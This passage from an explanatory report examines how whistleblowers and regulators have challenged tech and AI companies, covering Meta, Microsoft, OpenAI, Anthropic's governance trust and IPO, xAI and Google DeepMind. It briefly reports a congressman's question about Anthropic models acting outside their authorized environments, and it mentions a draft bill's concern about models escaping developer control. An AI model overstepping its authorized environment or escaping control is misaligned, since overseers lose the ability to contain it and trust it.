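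Zatko himself did better than most whistleblowers. Shortly before he complained, Twitter had paid him about $7 million in a separation settlement that left him free to talk to regulators and Congress, according to WeMoral's *Peiter Zatko the Twitter whistleblower who warned Congress*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. He later worked for two federal agencies.

Baig, who says he was head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, also alleged breaches of an FTC order, but he took his concerns to the SEC. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports his lawsuit's claim that Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about his SEC tip. Meta gave poor performance as the reason.

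In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge dismissed Baig's retaliation claim because he had not adequately alleged that he reported a breach of SEC rules or a fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). He had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers matters such as accounting controls, and the judge did not think his security warnings were about those. She did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure or whether Meta had broken the FTC order, so his complaint may still have had merit under a different law.

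A complaint to the FTC might not have moved quickly either. Since May 2023 the agency has been trying to tighten its order against Meta, including by changing the makeup of the board. Meta went to court to stop it, and in July 2025 the FTC paused its proceeding until those cases end. An existing order shortens a regulator's legal argument, but a rich company can still spend years contesting it.

### Letters, hearings and publicity

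Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained to the FTC without an order to cite. In December 2023 he warned Microsoft that its AI image generator, Copilot Designer, too easily produced violent and sexual pictures. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*, he posted about his concerns on LinkedIn, removed the post when Microsoft's lawyers asked, and wrote to US senators. In March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board. His letter to the FTC, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, said he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

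The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to say more, Fortune (2024) reported. It has not announced any action since. Microsoft thanked Jones for testing the tool and said it had recommended that he use its internal channels, according to The Durango Herald. Within days of the publicity, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, a small change that apparently resulted from the press coverage. No federal rule set a safety standard for image generators, so to act against Microsoft the FTC would probably have had to show that the company had misled people about the tool, for example by offering it as suitable for all ages.

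Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, made more serious accusations and got much more attention. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, and in April she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had undermined US national security to build its business in China (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*). She had also filed complaints with the SEC and the Justice Department, according to Digital Watch's *Whistle-blower claims Meta is hindering legislative engagement*. Meta says her claims are outdated or false. Neither agency has announced a case.

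The agencies' silence may be due to the age of her accusations, since the SEC usually has five years to seek a penalty and most of the events she described took place before 2018. The agencies may also have investigated without saying so. Her accusations were not especially vague, so a lack of detail does not explain the silence.

Days after Wynn-Williams's book came out, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting it or criticizing the company. Meta argues that she accepted arbitration when she took a $780,000 payout on leaving (Law360, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). Her lawsuit to overturn the order accuses Meta of seeking "untold millions of dollars" that she does not have (Wynn-Williams, 2026, *Complaint*). The order still bound her in early December 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling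 Its Dark Secrets*). Meta says she remains free to complain to government agencies, but her lawyers say the order keeps her from answering lawmakers' questions.

Two senators wrote to Zuckerberg about her treatment in July 2026. Senator Hawley's letter, described in his office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), objected to "retaliatory arbitration". In the other, Senator Grassley's office (2026) returned to questions it had first asked Meta in April 2025. Her case has so far produced a hearing, letters and a bestseller, which roughly fits the idea that broad public accusations lead mainly to publicity. However, Haugen also began with a Senate hearing, and the states did not sue until two years later.

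### What studies of whistleblowing have measured

Famous cases are a biased sample. Reporters prefer large companies, striking documents and insiders who will give their names, and a complaint seldom becomes known if an agency quietly rejects it or the company quietly fixes the problem. In its 2023 fiscal year, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and gave rewards to 68 people. These figures suggest how unusual Haugen and Zatko are, though they don't give a success rate, because rewards require large penalties and often come years after the tip. The Justice Department has said it joins fewer than a quarter of the lawsuits that whistleblowers bring over fraud against the government.

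The best-known study of enforcement is by Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*. They compared 658 US enforcement actions over misleading financial reports from 1978 to 2012, of which 148 involved a whistleblower. After accounting for differences between the companies and the violations, they found that a whistleblower's involvement went with:

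- about $93 million more in penalties against the company;
- about $56 million more in penalties against its employees;
- prison sentences about 27 months longer for executives.

Regulators also started proceedings sooner in these cases. These effects are large, but every case in the sample had already led to enforcement, so the study cannot show whether a tip makes a regulator more likely to act. Insiders may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

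*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Luigi Zingales later signed the April 2025 letter about OpenAI. Employees exposed 17% of the alleged frauds and the SEC 7%. In health care, where insiders can often earn a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

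These results apply poorly to governance disputes. Accounting fraud depends on hidden facts, so an insider who reveals them can save investigators years of work, and the rule against it is fairly clear. OpenAI announced its restructuring on its own website, and people disagreed mainly about what the law allowed. A former employee's opinion on Delaware charity law is less useful to a regulator than an accountant's copy of the real sales figures. The findings would apply better to an insider with board minutes showing that the nonprofit's directors had sold its control for too little. The figure on retaliation probably applies best, since an employer's anger does not depend much on which law the employee cites.

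### How the OpenAI appeal differed

Haugen and Zatko went to regulators confidentially before their names became public, and they were useful because of what they knew or could document. The OpenAI signatories published their letter within a week of sending it, and almost everything in it came from public sources. That made the appeal safer for them, and anyone could check their legal argument without trusting them, but the attorneys general learned few new facts from it.

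Timing helped the OpenAI group. Most of the harm that Haugen and Zatko described had already happened, so regulators had to investigate it and then prove a case. Bonta and Jennings were reviewing a transaction that had not closed, so they could ask for changes before anyone had bought shares in the new company, and they got several of the changes they asked for.

OpenAI also needed the officials who received the appeal to promise not to object to the deal, which they could have asked a court to block. Theranos was in a similar position because it needed a laboratory certificate. Facebook didn't need the SEC's permission to keep running Instagram, and Microsoft didn't need the FTC's to keep offering its image generator. Delay did little harm to those two companies, but OpenAI risked losing part of SoftBank's investment if the deal was delayed.

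That advantage mostly ended when the restructuring closed in October 2025. An insider who now believes that OpenAI is breaking its promises is closer to Zatko's position, and can cite an agreement but has to prove that the company breached it. The states' case against Meta suggests that internal documents would help such a person more than another legal argument. Bonta used California's Unfair Competition Law against Meta and again when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Meta settlement also provides for an independent auditor, which California's memorandum with OpenAI does not. The auditor has wide access to the company and the right to take concerns straight to the attorneys general. With such an auditor at OpenAI, the public would depend less on employees willing to risk their jobs.

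## Companies that were never charities

Bonta and Jennings could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have never been charities, so no attorney general is responsible for holding them to a charitable purpose. An insider who objects to a change in their governance has to find some other law the company is breaking.

### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Ordinary shareholders could elect directors who cared mainly about profit, so in 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it Class T stock, which carries the power to elect directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard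 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now choose four of the seven.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic says the trust's arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety.

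*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

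The trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard to say who can change the trust. Fortune (2026) reported that, before Anthropic listed its shares, a supermajority of its investors could end the arrangement. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement.

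The stock-market listing gave the founders more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26, describes a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Selling more stock cannot dilute that percentage. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

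Employees also get their own stock, Class E, which has no financial value and gives them a vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, and the founders need the employees' votes, Anthropic's staff could protect the trust by voting no. OpenAI's staff had no comparable vote, as employees, on the restructuring, which is partly why some of them turned to attorneys general.

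An insider could still try to involve Delaware's attorney general by arguing that a trust for humanity's benefit is effectively a charity. That argument would be difficult to win because Anthropic describes the trust's role as helping the company balance its public benefit against stockholders' returns, and a charity cannot exist to serve stockholders.

### A weaker promise and a public offering

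Anthropic's best-known voluntary commitment was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that pausing would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists this "weakening its own safety pledge" among the company's contradictions that year.

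Anthropic did not need any official's permission to change its safety framework. California's SB 53 lets a large developer do so as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee could report Anthropic for breaking a promise still in force, but not simply for replacing it with a weaker one.

Anthropic's public offering gives insiders a firmer basis for a complaint. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic can be liable to investors for material errors in its registration statement, even unintentional ones. If it had overstated the trust's independence there, an employee with the trust agreement could show the SEC the error.

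However, Anthropic was frank about much of this. It told investors that holders of its ordinary Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. It also warned of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, although Mowshowitz thinks it played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A shareholder who knew this before buying would struggle to claim deception.

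The listing also makes it easier for stockholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because a group now needs to own only $2 million of shares to do so. Some long-serving employees probably own that much. But a court would not overturn a decision merely because the directors gave safety too little weight.

### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026) and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This was the most widely read warning from an Anthropic insider, but it was not about the trust.

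Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Their agreement makes the warning harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, but it is evidence of what researchers believed, not of wrongdoing by the company.

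Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had worked there for four months. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the stock made him more credible, but it also meant he could not use it to sue over the directors' balancing duty.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would do so later, under pressure to race. This helps explain why his warning went to Congress instead of a regulator. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law, and neither the SEC nor an attorney general can do much about a forecast of extinction.

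Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes proposals that went well beyond Anthropic:

- a bipartisan bill to require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems;
- a planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence;
- a bipartisan select committee on AI.

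The Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed no urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The day after Solender's article appeared, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) said that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing a bill to let federal regulators block catastrophic models. The claim is uncertain because Solender had not mentioned such a bill and no other outlet is known to have confirmed the report.

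The warning also reached local government. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's City Council, asked Coxon to testify on October 5 alongside representatives of AI companies while the council considered a package of safety bills, according to The Straits Times (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). No law is known to have resulted from the resignation.

A narrower disclosure might have been more useful to an investigator. Six days before Coxon's post, Casar wrote to Dario Amodei about security incidents involving Anthropic's models. He complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized environments in the past year (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). An employee who knew that number could have given a regulator a fact to check against Anthropic's public statements.

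### xAI and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had ended this status by May 9, 2024. On that date, Musk was suing OpenAI in an earlier case for abandoning its own mission. xAI did not announce the change, and a year later Altman and OpenAI's lawyers were still describing it as a PBC.

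No insider or regulator is known to have objected when xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, and few could have known about it. A Nevada company can give up that status by a shareholder vote without asking any official. xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought the combined company. CBS News reported that SpaceX raised $75 billion in its public offering that June.

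Losing the status may have made little practical difference, because Nevada, like Delaware, mostly leaves enforcement to shareholders and people inside the company. Officials have found it easier to act on xAI's products. In January 2026, Bonta investigated the company over sexualized images that its chatbot, Grok, had made of real people without their consent, and ordered it to stop. He did not need to show anything about xAI's mission or who controlled it.

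Google DeepMind's dispute began over the laboratory's independence from Google. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more autonomy, including through a legal structure used by nonprofits, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

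In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking its leaders to end military customers' access to its technology and create a body to prevent military use in future, TIME reported. Google instead dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 London employees were trying to join a union.

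The signatories wrote to their own managers, and it is hard to name an authority that could have granted their request. Britain's Central Arbitration Committee can make an employer recognize a union that has enough support, but the bargaining it imposes covers pay, hours and holidays, not the choice of customers. British whistleblower law protects reports of danger to people's health or safety even when no one has broken the law, but the officials approved to receive reports do not supervise an AI company's mission or its sales to armies. An export regulator could act if an insider showed that Google had supplied controlled military technology without a license.

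American staff could go to the National Labor Relations Board, which protects employees who act together over working conditions. Google fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and some of them took their case to the board. The board could order Google to rehire workers who won their case, but it could not cancel the contract.

| Company | Tool that would fit | What an insider would have to show | Main limit |
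|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Securities disclosure | The registration statement misdescribed the trust's powers or left out an important safety problem | Anthropic may lawfully have weak governance if it describes it accurately |
| Anthropic | Shareholder suit over the PBC's balancing duty | Directors ignored the public benefit, were uninformed or had a conflict | The plaintiffs need enough stock, and courts defer to directors |
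| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Consumer deception law | xAI made a specific false claim about a product's safety | It does not restore the lost PBC status |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Securities disclosure | SpaceX misled investors about xAI's risks or Musk's conflicts of interest | SpaceX never had to promise a public benefit |
| Google DeepMind | Labor law | Google punished staff for protected collective action | It protects the staff but does not decide who the customers are |

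### The FTC's inquiry

Consumer deception is also the basis of the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 document demands are about 50 pages long for each company and cover marketing materials, among other things. On October 26, the day Anthropic filed to go public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

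No insider is publicly known to have contributed to the inquiry, and Curi does not mention one. The companies had disclosed enough about their security incidents to interest the agency without a tip. Coxon's post came about five weeks before the demands became public, but he had not alleged deceptive marketing, so the timing is little evidence of a link. The FTC might still have confidential sources, or find some when it questions employees.

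The inquiry could produce the kind of evidence Casar failed to get. If internal logs contradicted what Anthropic or OpenAI told customers about safeguards, the FTC would have a fairly conventional case. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs models. It also expected disproportionate government scrutiny, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence behind any charges. Even a successful case would not give the FTC a say in who chooses Anthropic's directors.

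### Should voluntary commitments become binding?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, and Google withdrew its weapons pledge, all without needing an official's consent. Supporters of enforceable rules can fairly ask how much the public should rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes a burden.

Companies have serious reasons to keep such commitments voluntary. A safety test that made sense in 2023 may be useless for a model built in 2026, and a company that binds itself alone may lose to one that does not. Enforcement can also make companies promise less. Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 was weaker than its existing voluntary one, which suggests that this is a real danger.

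Competition is a better argument for rules that cover every developer than for no rules, and Anthropic seems to agree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a federal bill that the company has proposed. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test developers' models and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

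Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These limits would also protect Anthropic, whose flagship models the White House had shut down in June, according to Stan. The bill would override some state AI laws, which could leave insiders with fewer officials to approach.

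That threshold would not cover a company that weakened its trust or gave up its PBC status. A more modest rule could require AI companies to give public notice before they change who controls them or withdraw a published safety commitment. California's memorandum similarly requires the OpenAI Foundation to give 21 days' notice of some changes. Companies could still revise outdated promises. Under such a rule, xAI's employees would have had a chance to object before the company gave up its PBC status. Instead, the public learned of the change more than a year after it happened.
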